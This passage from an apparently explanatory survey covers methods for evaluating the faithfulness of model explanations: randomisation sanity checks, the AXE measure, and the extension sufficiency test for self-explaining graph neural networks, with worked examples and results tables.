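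Researchers still use these tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied them to networks that locate objects in images. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that a new model's maps changed greatly after randomisation and infers that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That inference is too strong, because an explainer that used the weights only to seed a random number generator, or one that reversed a perfect ranking, would also pass.

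The same limit applies to the bias towards blurry maps. A randomly placed block does very well in ROAR, but it fails the randomisation test if it stays in the same place when the weights change. An explainer that places a new block every time it runs passes the test, though running it twice on the same network would show that its map changes even when the weights don't.

### Predicting the model's outputs

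AXE, the method that Rawal and colleagues propose for evaluation without ground truth, replaces the true labels with the model's own predictions. It rates an explanation highly if the features it names are enough to predict what the model will output. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each example, select the $n$ features with the largest absolute scores.
2. Find the $k$ examples in the dataset that are most similar in those features.
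3. Predict the model's output for the example from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Report how often the prediction is right.

Rawal and colleagues base AXE on three principles. The score should allow the best explanation to differ between examples (local contextualization) and between models (model relativism). It should stay the same if the model's behaviour changes only on unrealistic inputs (on-manifold evaluation). Deletion tests violate the last principle because they run the model on altered inputs.

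Their illustration has two features and four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model outputs 1 if $x_1$ is positive and ignores $x_2$. For the point (2, 2), nearly all neighbours with a similar $x_1$ have an output of 1, so $x_1$ scores about 1 as an explanation. Neighbours with a similar $x_2$ are evenly split, so $x_2$ scores about 0.5.

AXE avoids one of ROAR's mistakes. In the earlier example, the model used only $x_1$ (80% agreement with the label) and ignored $x_2$ (90%), but ROAR gave the better score to the explanation that named $x_2$. Under AXE, the correct explanation scores higher because $x_1$ predicts the model's output perfectly, while $x_2$ matches it in only 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases. But if $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, both explanations score 100%, so AXE can't show which feature the model uses.

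The main experiment used lending and criminal-justice models that base their decisions on race or gender but behave differently on unrealistic inputs, so that LIME or SHAP attributes those decisions to a harmless feature. In all ten comparisons, AXE gave higher scores to explanations that identified the protected feature than to those that identified the harmless one. Of two measures based on altering the inputs, one failed this test in three comparisons and the other in seven.

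The harmless features still scored between 0.68 and 0.77, although the models did not use them on real data. AXE scores therefore need a baseline. For example, if a model rejects 70% of applicants, always predicting "rejected" matches its decisions 70% of the time.

AXE also ignores the signs of the importance scores, so it cannot settle whether SHAP or Integrated Gradients gave the right sign for the diabetes patient's body mass index. It gave SHAP's explanation 1.0 and Integrated Gradients' explanation 0.8, a difference of one neighbour out of five.

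Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, propose using AXE to distinguish models that make similar predictions but may work differently. The paper reports the same ten comparisons. However, the only information AXE uses about a model is its predictions on the dataset. If two models agree on every example, a given explanation gets the same score for both, even if one relies on a feature and the other on a copy of that feature.

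AXE is also vulnerable to explainers that encode the answer in their choice of features. For each example, an explainer could select a feature on which the example's neighbours happen to have the right output. With 20 useless features, each right half the time independently of the others, at least one would be right in practically every case. So far, Rawal and colleagues have applied AXE only to tabular data and models with two possible outputs.

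### Self-explaining networks

A self-explaining GNN produces an explanation as part of its prediction. An extractor selects a small part of the graph, and a classifier predicts the class from that part alone. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that the explanation can still be unfaithful.

In an example from Azzolin and colleagues, a graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which do not affect the label. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node for positive graphs and the green one for the rest. The classifier only has to recognise the colour of the selected node. The network then classifies every graph correctly, but its explanations never include a red or blue node. Azzolin and colleagues prove that five published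 designs can achieve the best possible accuracy with explanations of this kind.

ROAR would correctly fail these explanations. After the selected node is removed from each graph, the red and blue nodes still determine the class, so a new network remains accurate. Keep and retrain would give the same explanations the best possible score, because the colour of the one remaining node reveals the class.

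To test measures of faithfulness, Azzolin and colleagues trained networks to give irrelevant explanations. This had little effect on accuracy, which on MUTAG was 79.6% for a design called GSAT, compared with 80.6% after ordinary training. A good measure should reject all of these explanations. The table shows the percentage of GSAT's explanations that each of several measures rejected.

| Treatment of the graph | Coloured nodes | Handwritten digits | MUTAG | Film reviews |
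|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation | 12 | 65 | 21 | 51 |
| Remove the explanation | 15 | 38 | 5 | 19 |
| Replace the rest with part of another graph | 3 | 99 | 99 | 7 |
| Remove random edges outside the explanation | 11 | 99 | 70 | 14 |
| EST | 49 | 100 | 94 | 62 |

EST, the extension sufficiency test, is their own measure. For a graph $G$ with explanation $R$ and a network $f$, it is

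$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big),$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. The tester keeps the explanation, adds back various parts of the rest of the graph, and looks for the largest change in the prediction. If the explanation really is sufficient, none of these additions should matter.

Suppose a negative graph has three red nodes and one blue node, and its explanation is the green node. Deleting everything else leaves red and blue tied at zero, so the network still selects green and predicts "negative". A test that keeps only the explanation therefore accepts it. EST can also test the green node together with the violet and blue nodes. Blue nodes then outnumber red ones, so the prediction changes to "positive" and EST rejects the explanation.

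There are too many such subgraphs to try them all, so Azzolin and colleagues tried 50 per graph. This is one reason EST missed about half of the unfaithful explanations on the coloured graphs. With more attempts, the rejection rate rose to about 65%.

The rejection rates alone do not show that EST is accurate, since a measure that rejected every explanation would score 100%. Results from ordinary training are more informative. On the handwritten digits, where GSAT correctly highlighted the digit, EST rejected only 2.4% of its explanations. Another design, SMGNN, classified 86.8% of the images correctly but highlighted background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. The SMGNN result also shows that misleading explanations can arise without manipulation.

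EST runs the original network, so it does not change the model as ROAR does, but distribution shift can make it reject a faithful explanation. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider it worse to approve a misleading explanation. EST also does not penalise explanations for including irrelevant parts. On the film reviews, GSAT returned the whole graph as its explanation after ordinary training, and EST rejected none of these explanations.
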